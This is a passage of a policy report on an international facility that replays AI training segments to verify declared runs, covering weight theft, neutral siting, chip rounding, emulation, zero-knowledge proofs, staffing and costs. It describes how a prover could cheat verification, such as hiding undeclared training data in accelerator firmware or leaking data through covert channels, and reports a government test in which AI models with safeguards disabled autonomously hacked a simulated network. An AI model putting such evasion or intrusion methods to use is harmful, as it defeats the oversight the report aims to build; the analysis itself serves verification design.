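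## Can the facility keep secrets, and where should it stand?

A swipe reveals a little about a plant, such as how far its operator has enriched uranium, whereas a checkpoint contains the model itself. At the precision developers commonly use, the weights of the hypothetical trillion-weight model fit into two terabytes, an eighth of the size of its full checkpoint. A thief could carry them out on one small drive or send them over a 100-gigabit connection in under three minutes.

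SecurityWeek points out that the owner might never notice the theft. The thief would also skip much of the training, since a checkpoint from halfway through the example run takes five million chip-days to produce.

A replay facility could not share its files as the CTBTO does. If it sent a checkpoint to 187 governments, the number that have signed the test-ban treaty, and each had a 1 percent chance of having it stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be about 85 percent.

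### How the IAEA protects confidential data

The IAEA is a better guide here because it also has to reach findings from evidence it cannot publish. Its model safeguards agreement, from the early 1970s, requires the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may ask only for the information it needs, and only staff who need that information for their work may see it.

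The same agreement lets a state keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises, where IAEA staff read them. The state must keep them available for later checks. The Additional Protocol of 1997, which most states have since accepted, added "managed access". A state may cover equipment or switch off screens before inspectors enter a room, provided the inspectors can still do their job. Both rules are precedents for leaving the most sensitive evidence where it is.

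Hackers broke into an old IAEA server in 2012 and published contact details of more than 100 experts who had worked with the agency. The IAEA said it had shut the server down some time before and believed the hackers had taken no safeguards data. Its confidential reports to member states leak far more often, and news agencies regularly describe them within hours.

Iran has made graver accusations against the IAEA. After an official from its Natanz enrichment plant was assassinated in January 2012, an Iranian diplomat told the UN Security Council that the killers might have used information from the agency's interviews with scientists. In June 2025 Iranian officials accused the agency of passing scientists' names to Israel. No public evidence confirms either charge, but inspections have served as cover for spying. In 1999 The Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used the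 UN commission then disarming Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military for years without the UN's knowledge. That commission was separate from the IAEA, although the two inspected Iraq side by side.

Planners of a replay facility should assume that its members will try the same. Cankaya suggests that the prover could insist on inspection teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another. The IAEA has survived its leaks partly because none of them gave away a whole nuclear programme, whereas one stolen checkpoint would give away a whole model.

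### How strong an attacker must the site withstand?

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed five security levels for AI developers in the RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a Level 1 system can fend off amateurs, Level 3 deals with crime syndicates and insiders, and Level 5 is for developers that are a priority target for a state's hackers. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 distinct kinds of attack in its summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*.

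A replay site would need Level 5, because the governments most likely to use it are also the most capable attackers. RAND's benchmark for such an attack is an operation by about 1,000 experts, with knowledge years ahead of published research, who spend years and up to $1 billion on one target. A replay site would also have to let those governments' employees in to inspect it, whereas an ordinary Level 5 site could keep them out.

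Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody believed any civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a capable state, and that reaching this level of security would take years of sustained effort. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues released a first version of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, only in May 2026.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a Level 5 site for running finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, limits connections to the outside, and keeps the software fixed. It also uses data diodes, which are links that carry data in only one direction. A replay site could accept slow connections more easily than a commercial data centre, since it has no customers waiting for answers. Keeping the software fixed would be a bigger problem, because every training run has its own code and the site has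 to execute that code on machines that hold secrets.

Like the weights, the ideas behind a model, such as an unpublished training method, are worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can convey some of these ideas. The files for a segment contain many of them because they include the training code.

Computers emit radio waves and sound and cause fluctuations in their power supply, and an attacker can hide messages in all of these. Cankaya thinks limiting these hidden channels to less than a few kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, two terabytes of weights would take about 500 years to leak, while a page of notes would take less than half a minute. A limit like this can therefore protect the weights well, but the parties would have to seal the site more tightly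 to protect ideas that fit on a few pages.

### The UK test of December 2026

AI has made expert attacks easier to carry out. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help. The institute, part of the British government, calls Zero Energy its hardest test of this kind. Unlike in earlier tests, it had not deliberately left the models a way in.

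GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the newer model's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. The models tested hypotheses and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen before in its simulated networks.

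Several conditions favoured the models. The institute had disabled the safeguards that normally make them refuse to help with hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network had automatic defences but no security staff to notice and stop an intruder. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended, but no login credentials. Other conditions made the task harder or just different. The models had no internet access. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search.

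The setup error makes the result more relevant to a replay site. An attacker there would also begin with a foothold, because the prover's code runs inside the site from the start and the verifier helps choose the equipment. The lack of defenders makes the result less relevant, because guards and engineers from both sides would be watching a replay site. The network's design also makes it less relevant, because the institute imitated a company's IT system, which does many jobs, whereas a replay site could leave out nearly everything except replay.

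Low cost helps an attacker most in preparation. Cankaya points out that a state can practise on a secret copy of the verification equipment and then use only the attacks that work reliably. At $168 each, 10,000 practice runs would cost about $1.7 million. The defenders can use the same models to look for weaknesses before the site opens, but the attacker needs only one serious weakness that they failed to find and fix.

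### A site in a neutral country

China would worry about theft and tampering if the facility were in the United States, and the United States would have the same worry if it were in China. Harack and colleagues think a state not strongly aligned with either would be among the best hosts. Neither party would then control the roads, power supply and customs posts around a building that holds the other's secrets.

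The best argument for this site is that it treats both parties alike. It can protect both the prover's model and the verifier's secret tests, and one facility could serve many data centres. Harack and colleagues also see a political advantage if the parties move large amounts of their own computing power there. A state that left the agreement would risk losing those chips, so its promise to stay would be more credible.

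The host remains a danger because it could always take the data centre by force, just as it could take a guarded embassy. The agreement between the IAEA and Austria gives the Seibersdorf laboratories legal protection, which works because Austria respects it. The host, and any state able to put pressure on it, would be much more tempted by a frontier model checkpoint than by a box of swipe samples.

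Harack and colleagues therefore expect that each party might reserve the right to wipe or even destroy every device with a memory in the building, without asking the other. Cankaya describes a way of wiping machines that the other side can check, which fills their memory with random data and then asks for random pieces of it. This takes tens of minutes for a group of accelerators and hours for their drives, which might be too slow if soldiers were already at the gate. The site could prepare by keeping everything on its drives encrypted. In an emergency it would then only have to destroy the keys and cut the power, since working memory soon fades without electricity.

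A right to wipe also lets a cheating prover stop a replay it is about to fail. The damage is limited, because the verifier still has the hashes and can ask for the same segment again. The agreement would have to require the prover to keep its own copy and answer the second request.

Having sites in several countries would prevent any one host from extracting concessions by threatening a shutdown. It would also allow a second replay elsewhere if the parties disagreed about the first. But every site that receives a checkpoint is another place where someone could steal it. If five sites each had a 2 percent chance of a theft, the chance of at least one theft would be almost 10 percent. The parties could reduce this risk by sending each segment to one site and using another only in a dispute.

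### Three clusters inside the prover's data centre

Cankaya's on-site auditing environment avoids the journey altogether. It consists of at least three small clusters in the prover's own data centre, each isolated from outside networks. The prover trusts one cluster, the verifier another and a third party the last. Their hardware and software come from different sources, so that one hidden flaw is unlikely to affect all of them. A check works like this:

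1. The verifier sends a list of hashes through a one-way link. The sending end has a laser but no detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser. The prover watches the link with optical splitters to make sure that no light travels backwards.
2. The prover feeds the matching files to all the clusters at once.
3. Each cluster checks the files against the hashes, repeats the computation and reaches a verdict.
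4. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they disagree, no verdict leaves the environment and the parties investigate.
5. An agreed verdict passes through a device that the prover controls. The device converts the light into an electrical signal and back again and sends it on at a random moment, which removes any message hidden in the light or its timing. The verifier's cluster gets a copy of what the device sends, so the prover cannot alter the verdict unnoticed.

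The environment might fill only three server racks, which the parties could guard far more closely than a whole data centre. It can still leak a little information. If the verifier's cluster deliberately gives a wrong answer, the environment produces no verdict, and the verifier learns one bit from the failure. Cankaya therefore suggests agreeing in advance on how many failures to tolerate before treating them as suspicious.

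Researchers in nuclear arms control have built devices on this principle. One of them, CIVET, examines radiation readings from a nuclear warhead, whose design is secret. It runs jointly developed software on hardware simple enough to inspect, and shows inspectors only whether the warhead has passed. Replaying AI training requires far more complex hardware than CIVET does.

The clusters' small size is a drawback for checking training. In the example with 10,000 segments, each segment takes 1,000 chip-days. A rack with 72 accelerators, a size that Nvidia sells, would need two weeks to replay one segment and could replay about 26 a year. If 1 percent of the segments were false, 26 replays would have only a 23 percent chance of including one. Each of the three clusters must do the whole computation, so matching the neutral site's 5,000 chips would take 15,000 on site. Cankaya's main worked example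 is a single request to a finished model, and a few racks could check many such requests because each takes so little computing. For training, the parties would need larger clusters or much shorter segments.

The verifier also gives up some physical control, because the prover controls the doors and power supply of the building that houses the verifier's cluster. The prover could seize the cluster when leaving the agreement, which would be a serious loss if it held secret questions about biological weapons. A plain replay requires no such questions, so the on-site design suits replay better than it suits tests of dangerous abilities.

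Many practical questions remain open, including some that Cankaya lists: how to install the clusters, how to feed data into them and how to supply them with power securely. A prover with 20 data centres would need either 20 environments, each another place where secrets could leak to the verifier, or a secure way to bring files from all 20 to a shared environment. If the prover could move the files among its own sites, they would at least stay in its territory.

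### The shared laboratory at Rokkasho

The IAEA's laboratory at Rokkasho shows that inspectors can work permanently on the inspected side's premises. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, a private company, owns the reprocessing plant there. The IAEA runs the laboratory together with the Nuclear Material Control Center, which carries out safeguards work for Japan's government, and analysts from both organisations use it.

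The plant's size explains why the IAEA wanted a laboratory on site. The plant has a design capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about eight tonnes of plutonium. A 1 percent error in measuring that plutonium would be 80 kilograms, and the IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. The agency therefore needs frequent, very precise analyses without waiting for shipments to Austria.

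The IAEA's safeguards agreements require it to make independent measurements, so it cannot simply adopt a Japanese result. It can also ship part of a sample to Seibersdorf and repeat the measurement there without Japanese involvement. Even if the IAEA rarely does this, the option matters because a dishonest partner could never be sure that a false result would go undetected.

Cankaya's design rules this out because the files must not leave the building. The third party's cluster has to be used instead, and both governments would have to trust that third party to some extent. The parties would therefore still need to find a neutral institution if they chose the on-site option, but its job would be smaller. It would supply and guard one cluster, without holding a rival's model in its own country.

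Rokkasho is also an easier case politically. Japan has opened all its nuclear material to the IAEA and benefits when the agency confirms that the material is used peacefully. The United States and China would be inviting each other's engineers into data centres that both regard as strategic assets.

### Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, England, is closer to that situation. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, opened it in 2010 under an arrangement with the British government, which worried that China might use the equipment to spy on or disrupt British networks. Huawei owned and funded the centre. The staff were Huawei employees with British security clearance who examined the company's source code. Harack and colleagues cite Huawei and Microsoft as companies that let governments see such code in tightly controlled rooms.

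In 2013 a committee of the British parliament objected to a centre whose staff worked for Huawei, the company they were checking. The government then set up an oversight board led by a senior official from GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, and auditors examined the centre's independence every year. The arrangement proved more independent than its ownership suggested. In 2018 and 2019 the board published severe criticism of Huawei's engineering, based on the work of Huawei employees. It added that Britain's cyber security agency did not think the Chinese state had caused the defects.

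The centre had more trouble showing that the code it reviewed was the code running in British networks. A program called a compiler translates source code into the machine code that network equipment runs, and the result depends on the compiler's version, its settings and sometimes even the time of day. The obvious test is to compile the reviewed code again and compare the result with the software in the equipment. For years the centre could not do this reliably, because Huawei's process for building software was too complicated to repeat exactly. The oversight board said in both reports that it could give only limited assurance.

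This test was effectively a replay, and it failed even though Huawei had handed over its source code. A mismatch could come from a hidden change or from untidy engineering, and the centre had no easy way to tell which. A replay facility would face the same difficulty if developers trained their models first and tried to make the runs repeatable afterwards. The agreement should require repeatable training from the start, and the parties should practise on harmless runs before anything depends on the outcome.

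The centre did not determine Huawei's future in Britain. In July 2020 the government ordered operators to remove the company's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, after new American sanctions cut Huawei off from many of the chips it had used. The decision concerned equipment Huawei might build in future from unfamiliar parts, which past inspections could not assess.

### Mathematical proof instead of a facility

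A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that anyone can use to check that a computation produced a certain result, without learning anything about the secret inputs. In the running example, State A would prove that training from the committed checkpoint 41 on the committed data produces the committed checkpoint 42. State A would generate the proof on its own computers and send it to State B, which would not need to see the files or place a machine near them. In the best case, the parties would need neither a neutral host nor a shared cluster.

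The obstacle is the time needed to compute a proof. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM, which in 2024 needed 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed a text of 2,048 tokens, or word fragments. The chip can process such a text in about a third of a second, so the proof took roughly 2,400 times as long. That measurement is for running a finished model. For training, *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) reports about 15 minutes to prove one step of an image-recognition model with ten million weights. The example model has 100,000 times as many weights.

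Random sampling reduces the computing needed for proofs enough to make them practical for some purposes. Cankaya imagines a developer with 200,000 accelerators that uses 100 of them to generate proofs for randomly chosen requests to a model the size of zkLLM's. Those 100 accelerators could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all the proofs were valid, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.03 percent of that day's requests broke the rules.

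Proving whole training segments would still take far too much computing. In zkLLM's measurements, a model 100 times larger took only about ten times as long to prove, so the extra computing shrinks relative to the work being proved as models grow. If this trend held for training and for a model with a trillion weights, a proof would take about 240 times as much computing as the work it covered. Replaying 300 of the 10,000 segments repeats 3 percent of the original run, so proving those segments would take about seven times as much computing as the whole run.

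Proving single steps instead of whole segments would take less computation. If each segment had 100 steps, proofs for 300 randomly chosen steps would take about 7 percent of the original computation. However, A would have to commit to the model's state after every step, and 300 steps would cover much less of the run than 300 segments. A violation confined to a few hundred steps out of a million would almost certainly go undetected.

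Rounding is also a problem for zero-knowledge proofs, which work with whole numbers and so have to imitate the way a particular chip rounds. Cankaya calls doing this inside a proof an open problem. Most current systems also require the developer to reveal the model's architecture, such as the number of layers, which many developers keep secret. A proof, like a replay, covers only the declared run, so the parties would still need network taps and inspectors in the data centre.

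Harack and colleagues expect that dramatic progress could quickly make these proofs the most practical way to check many claims about AI. That is a reason to start small. A neutral data centre with thousands of chips could be out of date soon after it opened, and much less would be lost if the same happened to three clusters in an existing building.

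## Whose chips, whose staff and whose money would the facility use?

Rival states can share a mass spectrometer fairly easily because the right answer does not depend on who built the instrument. Any laboratory can buy a spectrometer, calibrate it against reference materials and measure nearly the same isotope ratio in a uranium sample. The last digits of the numbers in a checkpoint, however, depend on how the chips rounded their sums, so a different make of chip can give a different answer without being faulty.

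An AI cluster is also harder to buy, keep current and trust than a mass spectrometer. American and Chinese firms design nearly all leading accelerators, so the facility would buy its equipment from companies subject to the laws of the states it checks. A mass spectrometer can serve for ten years or more, while accelerators become outdated within a few. Testing a spectrometer on samples of known composition reveals most faults, but a sabotaged chip can pass every test until a particular input activates its hidden function. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

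### American and Chinese chips

American developers mostly train on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Matching all of them would already take several clusters.

Chinese developers have used Nvidia chips too, but some are moving to Huawei's Ascend chips. On 1 December 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). The chips already handle large-scale user traffic (凤凰网, *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量*, 2026). The released code is for running a finished model, which is easier than training one. But Shan and Patel, in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026), expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028 or even 2027, partly because it cannot buy enough computing power elsewhere. A replay site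 that opened in the next few years might therefore have to check Chinese runs on both Nvidia and Ascend chips.

Export rules complicate the purchase of either kind of chip. The United States restricts sales of its most capable AI chips to China, and it can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export. A Chinese inspector who took apart an Nvidia server at a neutral site might therefore need an American licence. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department also warned that using certain Ascend chips, even outside China, could breach American export controls because the chips had probably been made with American technology. The parties would have to include exemptions for the site in their agreement, covering spare parts and repairs as well as the first delivery.

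Replacing chips is a recurring problem because Nvidia now releases a new generation about once a year, and the generations do arithmetic differently. Badash and colleagues found that when an A100 multiplies two small blocks of numbers, it adds the first eight products to the running total, then the next eight. The newer H100 adds all sixteen at once. To replay an old run, a site must keep the old chips working or find newer ones with the same arithmetic.

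Some newer chips do have the same arithmetic as the ones they replace. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran a seven-billion-weight model on seven Nvidia products. The H100 and its successor, the H200, gave results that were identical to the last bit. Results from the A100 and the A40 differed from each other, although Nvidia sells both as members of one generation. The site would therefore have to test replacement chips rather than rely on product names.

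The facility would also have to archive the software with the chips. A major update of Nvidia's programming tools changed the model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent on the same type of chip. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* that even a new driver can alter results without changes to the user's program.

### Buying matched hardware

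The parties could install one matched cluster for each main kind of chip. This suits how developers train models today, but it could double the cost of the hardware, and each cluster would come from a manufacturer under one party's influence. The site could reduce the danger of rigged deliveries by picking its chips at random from large shipments meant for ordinary customers, much as IAEA inspectors choose a container at random. A government would then have to sabotage nearly every chip its industry sells to reach the few that end up at the site. That would be risky, but a government might still try it if the sabotage were a hidden function that did nothing until someone activated it.

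Alternatively, each party could supply and maintain its own cluster at the site. American technicians would keep control of American chips, which would ease the export problem and keep spare parts available. But if State A's runs were replayed on machines that State A maintains, State B would have little reason to believe the result. Baker and colleagues' trusted cluster solves this problem by having the verifier supply the chips. However, the American government would then need a supply of current Ascend chips, and the Chinese government would need current Nvidia chips and possibly TPUs, which Google has traditionally kept in its own data centres.

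### Reproducing another chip's rounding in software

The site would not need matched hardware if software could reproduce any chip's rounding on any other machine. Cankaya's *Bit-Exact* paper shows that this is possible for running a finished model, using a program called an emulator that needs only ordinary processors.

To multiply two rows of numbers, an Nvidia chip lines up a group of products with the largest one, cuts off the digits beyond a fixed width, and adds what is left. The emulator does the same, using the group size and width of the chip it is emulating. The chip's circuits approximate some functions, such as exponentials. Cankaya fed a chip every possible 32-bit input to one of these functions and stored the answers in a four-gigabyte table. Software determines the order in which the chip combines larger partial sums, so the emulator also copies each program's order.

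For this to work, the prover must record the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the model among chips, the software versions, and how many requests the chips processed together. It does not have to slow down its own work.

Cankaya tested the emulator against four types of Nvidia chip, using Qwen3-4B, a Chinese open model with four billion weights. In one test on an A100 with a 4,000-token text, the emulator matched all 71 million intermediate numbers compared in one part of the model. Its main failure came on the H100 with a 100-token text, when Nvidia's software switched to an undocumented program and about 38 percent of the numbers in one layer differed. Cankaya ran the whole model only on short texts.

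Cankaya expects the emulator to be at least ten times slower than ordinary processor code, but did not measure the difference. That would be fast enough for spot checks on a finished model. By Cankaya's figures, about 30 server processors could check 3,200 requests a day to a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time.

The emulator has not been extended to training, which adds a backward calculation to work out how each weight should change. Some programs for this step add numbers in whatever order they arrive, which varies from run to run, so even a perfect emulator could not predict the exact result. Developers can avoid such programs. For example, Yang and colleagues describe the training software of DeepSeek's V4 model as deterministic from end to end.

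Ordinary processors would still be too slow to replay whole segments. The server processor in Cankaya's estimate manages about 16 trillion operations a second in practice. If an accelerator manages 400 trillion and emulation slows the work tenfold, one accelerator-day takes about 250 processor-days. A segment of 1,000 chip-days would then take 10,000 processors 25 days, and 300 segments would take them about 20 years. If each segment has 100 training steps, a single step would take 1,000 processors two and a half days. Emulation could therefore check a few individual steps but not replace the site's accelerators. Badash and colleagues suggest a version that would run on GPUs, but leave it to future work.

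Huawei's Ascend chips are the other gap. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) describes exact software models of Nvidia's matrix circuits. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) does the same for three generations of chips from AMD, Nvidia's American competitor, and checks the models against the hardware with ten million sets of random inputs. None of this work covers Ascend, where the differences can be large. The older Ascend 910A, for example, has no circuits for 32-bit matrix multiplication and has to approximate it with 16-bit circuits (*SGEMM-cube*, 2025). An emulator for Ascend looks feasible, because the same kind of testing has worked for two other manufacturers, but building one would require the chips or Huawei's cooperation.

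### Training that gives the same result on any chip

A developer can also make the original run's results independent of the chip. Donaghy and colleagues did this for OPEN-1B by fixing the order of every sum. Where chips handled a detail differently, such as numbers very close to zero, they made all of them match the least capable one. Anyone can now repeat a training step of the 48-GPU cluster on a single Nvidia GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor. However, training ran 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with standard software, a slowdown that no frontier developer would accept willingly.

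*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training with four-bit numbers that takes much less computation. These numbers have so few digits that the chip can often add thousands of their products without rounding, and a sum without rounding is the same in any order. The method checks whether each sum is guaranteed to avoid rounding and recalculates exactly those that aren't. In one test, 99.2 percent of the sums needed no more digits than the chip normally keeps.

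The team trained a model with eight billion weights for 200 steps, once on AMD chips and once on Nvidia chips. The two runs matched to the last bit after every step. With the manufacturers' usual software, the model's measured error differed between the two makes from the start, by up to 20 percent. The exact method took 12 to 60 percent longer than comparable four-bit training on larger inputs, and up to 77 percent longer on smaller ones.

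In the earlier example, 5,000 chips have to reproduce what 100,000 computed, but changing the number of chips normally changes the rounding. In the same experiments, Rhyner and colleagues switched between one, two and four chips during a run, and the result stayed identical. Four chips is far fewer than 100,000, but the mathematical argument does not depend on the number of chips.

CertiSum would suit a replay agreement better than emulation would, if developers adopt it before they train. It cannot help with runs that used other software or number formats. Rhyner and colleagues did not test Huawei's chips, although Huawei has announced that its Ascend 950 series supports the same four-bit format. A joint American and Chinese test on Ascend would be a cheap first project because it needs only a small public model and a few chips from each side.

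### Using an accelerator that nobody trusts

A chip that performs identical arithmetic can still be untrustworthy. In the system overview, Cankaya proposes putting a small trusted device in charge of a large untrusted accelerator. The device checks the files for a segment and passes them to the accelerator, but withholds the hash of checkpoint 42. When the accelerator returns its result, the device hashes it and compares the two hashes.

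A compromised accelerator has no result to copy, so it must run the computation. The device only stores, hashes and compares files, so each party could build its own from simple chips it understands, which is much easier than building a trustworthy accelerator.

The method protects the comparison but doesn't keep the model and the training code secret from the accelerator, so the room around it must stay sealed. A sabotaged accelerator can also spoil honest replays by returning nonsense, though repeating them on other machines would reveal this.

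Chips made in the prover's country could also be built to falsify the replay. State A might have added 50 undeclared documents to its training data and built a hidden function into its accelerators that adds the same documents during the replay. The chip would then do genuine training and arrive at the false checkpoint 42, and the small device would report a match. Fifty documents take up so little memory that A could easily hide them in the chip's firmware or among the declared files. To detect this, the verifier could replay some segments on chips from another country, which requires arithmetic that works on both, or emulate a few steps on its own processors.

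Portable training is valuable for security as well as convenience. If AMD, Nvidia and Ascend clusters must all produce the same hash, a saboteur would have to corrupt all three in the same way.

### Test workloads as reference materials

Laboratories trust their spectrometers largely because they repeatedly measure samples of known composition. A replay facility could do the same with test workloads, which are harmless training segments with known results. This idea is inferred from nuclear practice, not taken from a published design, but most of what it requires already exists.

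The parties could start by publicly training a few models together and publishing every hash. OPEN-1B already comes close, though it is too small to test a cluster of thousands of chips. The site would run a test workload before and after each real replay, as the Savannah River laboratory ran control samples alongside its uranium pellet. If either test failed, the site would discard the replay and look for the fault.

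The facility could also copy the IAEA's hidden controls by including test workloads, some correct and some with a deliberate error, such as a batch of data missing from the record. The operators would not know which were which, so a site that passed everything would soon be caught. Hiding a test from the chips would be harder, because they could be programmed to detect a well-known public model. The parties would therefore need to train new models for the tests from time to time and keep them secret until they had used them.

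Short tests could check the hardware itself. Badash and colleagues use sums in which large numbers cancel and leave a tiny remainder, and whether the remainder survives depends on how the chip works inside. Running such sums for a few seconds would show whether someone had replaced the H100s with another generation of chip, but would not reveal a hidden circuit that leaves the arithmetic unchanged.

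Digital tests are easier to supply than the IAEA's reference materials, which are slow to make and often scarce. Once a test workload exists, every site can have a perfect copy and pay only to store it.

### Who would work there?

The IAEA and the CTBTO employ international civil servants who are barred from taking instructions from governments, and a replay facility could adopt the same rule. The agencies' wide mix of nationalities would be harder to copy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that only a few companies currently have the computing power and resources for frontier AI, so most people who have operated clusters of tens of thousands of accelerators work for a few American and Chinese companies or their chip suppliers.

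A rule like the test-ban treaty's would exclude most of these people from a facility used mainly by the United States and China, because the treaty bars nationals of both the requesting and the inspected state from on-site inspection teams. The facility would do better to require that nobody works alone on sensitive equipment and that an American, a Chinese and a third-country engineer are present whenever someone opens a rack. Engineers from countries such as Switzerland, India or Singapore could learn the work on test workloads before the site handles real files.

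States would probably insist on a right to reject individual staff members, as they can with IAEA inspectors. Under the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, the Director General proposes an inspector and the state may refuse. The Director General must then propose someone else, but can refer repeated refusals to the Board of Governors if they hinder inspections.

States can use this right to keep out suspected spies, but they can also abuse it. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said they made up about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran. The agency could protest but had no way to force Iran to take them back.

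A replay facility would be more vulnerable to staff refusals because it would have fewer qualified people to choose from. The agreement could limit the share of proposed staff each party may refuse, just as a host state may exclude at most a quarter of the CTBTO's certified radionuclide laboratories. With the same limit, if the site proposed 40 engineers, each of the two parties could reject ten without giving reasons, and at least 20 would remain.

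The facility would need stricter rules than the nuclear organisations on where staff can work after they leave. An IAEA employee must keep confidential information secret after leaving, and a leaked plant drawing can often be traced. But an engineer who remembers an unpublished training method can use it at a new employer without writing anything down. The facility could bar former staff from working for AI developers for a year or two, by which time many of the methods would be out of date, but it would have to compensate them. If 150 people served for seven years each, about 21 would leave every year, and paying each $250,000 for a one-year ban would cost around $5 million annually.

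Pay is likely to be the main obstacle to recruitment. Experienced specialists at UN organisations in Vienna typically earn somewhat more than $100,000 a year after tax. Leading American AI companies often pay experienced engineers several hundred thousand dollars in salary and shares, and some receive more than a million. The facility would compete with them for engineers who keep large clusters running and secure, though it would not need people who invent new models. Governments could lend it specialists free of charge, as they do to the IAEA. But a borrowed expert who expects to return to a government laboratory has a reason to please that government, so the facility should keep such experts away from decisions about results.

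### What would 5,000 accelerators cost?

Nvidia does not publish prices for its large systems, so this estimate uses round figures. At $50,000 each, including a share of servers and network equipment, 5,000 accelerators would cost $250 million. Each would draw two kilowatts with cooling, so the site would need ten megawatts. At $15 million per megawatt, the building would cost $150 million.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
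|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | $250 million every four years | $62.5 million |
| Repairs and spare parts | 5 percent of the purchase price | $12.5 million |
| Building | $150 million over 20 years | $7.5 million |
| Electricity | 10 megawatts at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour | $10.5 million |
| Staff | 150 people at $250,000 each | $37.5 million |
| Total | | $130.5 million |

This is close to the CTBTO's whole budget of about $139 million for 2026, which pays for a worldwide sensor network as well as a data centre. It is also not far below the roughly €160 million a year that the IAEA spends on safeguards from its regular budget. A second cluster of the same size with Ascend chips would add about $93 million a year, if Huawei's systems cost as much to buy and run.

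The estimate leaves out protection against state hackers and spies, which could make the building far more expensive, but doubling the price of the building would add only $7.5 million a year. Chips make up nearly half the total, so it depends most on how often the site replaces them. Keeping them for six years would save about $21 million a year, but the site would need another way to check runs on newer chips.

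The facility is cheap compared with the hardware it checks. At the same price per accelerator, the 100,000 accelerators in the example would cost $5 billion, 20 times as much as the site's. Cankaya argues that governments and companies will accept verification more readily if it costs less than 10 percent of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent. The site would meet the 10 percent target by monitoring one such data centre and the 1 percent target by monitoring five or more, though it could then check each of them less often. If 300 replays take 60 days, the site can do six such checks a year at about $22 million each.

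### Who pays, and what does it buy?

If the United States and China split the cost, either could threaten to withhold its half. That threat would be weaker if they paid five years' running costs, about $650 million, into a reserve fund before the site opened, because a missed payment would not quickly stop the facility's work. Each would also have more reason to stay, since a party that left could lose its share of the fund.

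More contributors would also help, although late payments would still be a problem. A shortfall of about 16 percent, like the CTBTO's at the end of 2025, would leave the facility about $21 million short, equal to a third of its yearly spending on new chips. Postponing chip purchases would be tempting because the effects wouldn't show at first, but within a few years the facility could no longer match the hardware it was supposed to check.

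The companies under inspection could pay a fee for each declared run, for example in proportion to the computing power they used. This would be fair in that the largest runs create the most work. However, a facility funded by fees would earn more from companies that declared more runs, and might hesitate to offend its biggest customers. Governments could avoid this by collecting the fees themselves and giving the facility a fixed budget.

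Donating equipment would probably give a government more influence than donating money. A government that donated the accelerators could influence the facility without casting a vote, by delaying spare parts, choosing the firmware or deciding when to deliver the next generation. The IAEA can accept donated instruments with less worry because it can test them against reference materials and buy similar ones elsewhere. A replay facility should therefore take contributions in cash wherever it can and choose its own suppliers. Where it has no choice of supplier, as with chips that only one company makes, it could demand several years' worth of spares in advance.

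## What happens when a result does not match the declaration?

A laboratory can show that powder declared as 88 percent uranium contains only 87.5 percent, but not why. The operator may have stolen uranium, misread a scale or drawn the sample from an unusual part of the barrel. Somebody has to find the cause and decide on a response, which may range from a corrected form to sanctions. The IAEA, the CTBTO and the organisation that polices the ban on chemical weapons all separate this decision from the measurement, but they divide the two at different points.

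### Who measures and who judges

Evaluators in the IAEA's secretariat (the Director General and permanent staff) compare laboratory results with the state's declaration, ask the state to explain any difference, and report whether the explanation fits the evidence. The Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, decides whether the state has broken its obligations. If it finds a breach, it must report the case to the UN Security Council.

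The man-made uranium particles from three undeclared locations in Iran went through both stages. In November 2022, the Board called it "essential and urgent" for Iran to give "technically credible explanations" for them (IAEA, 2023). In June 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions and with China and Russia voting against. All the governments had the same findings from the secretariat, so they probably disagreed more about the consequences than about the particles.

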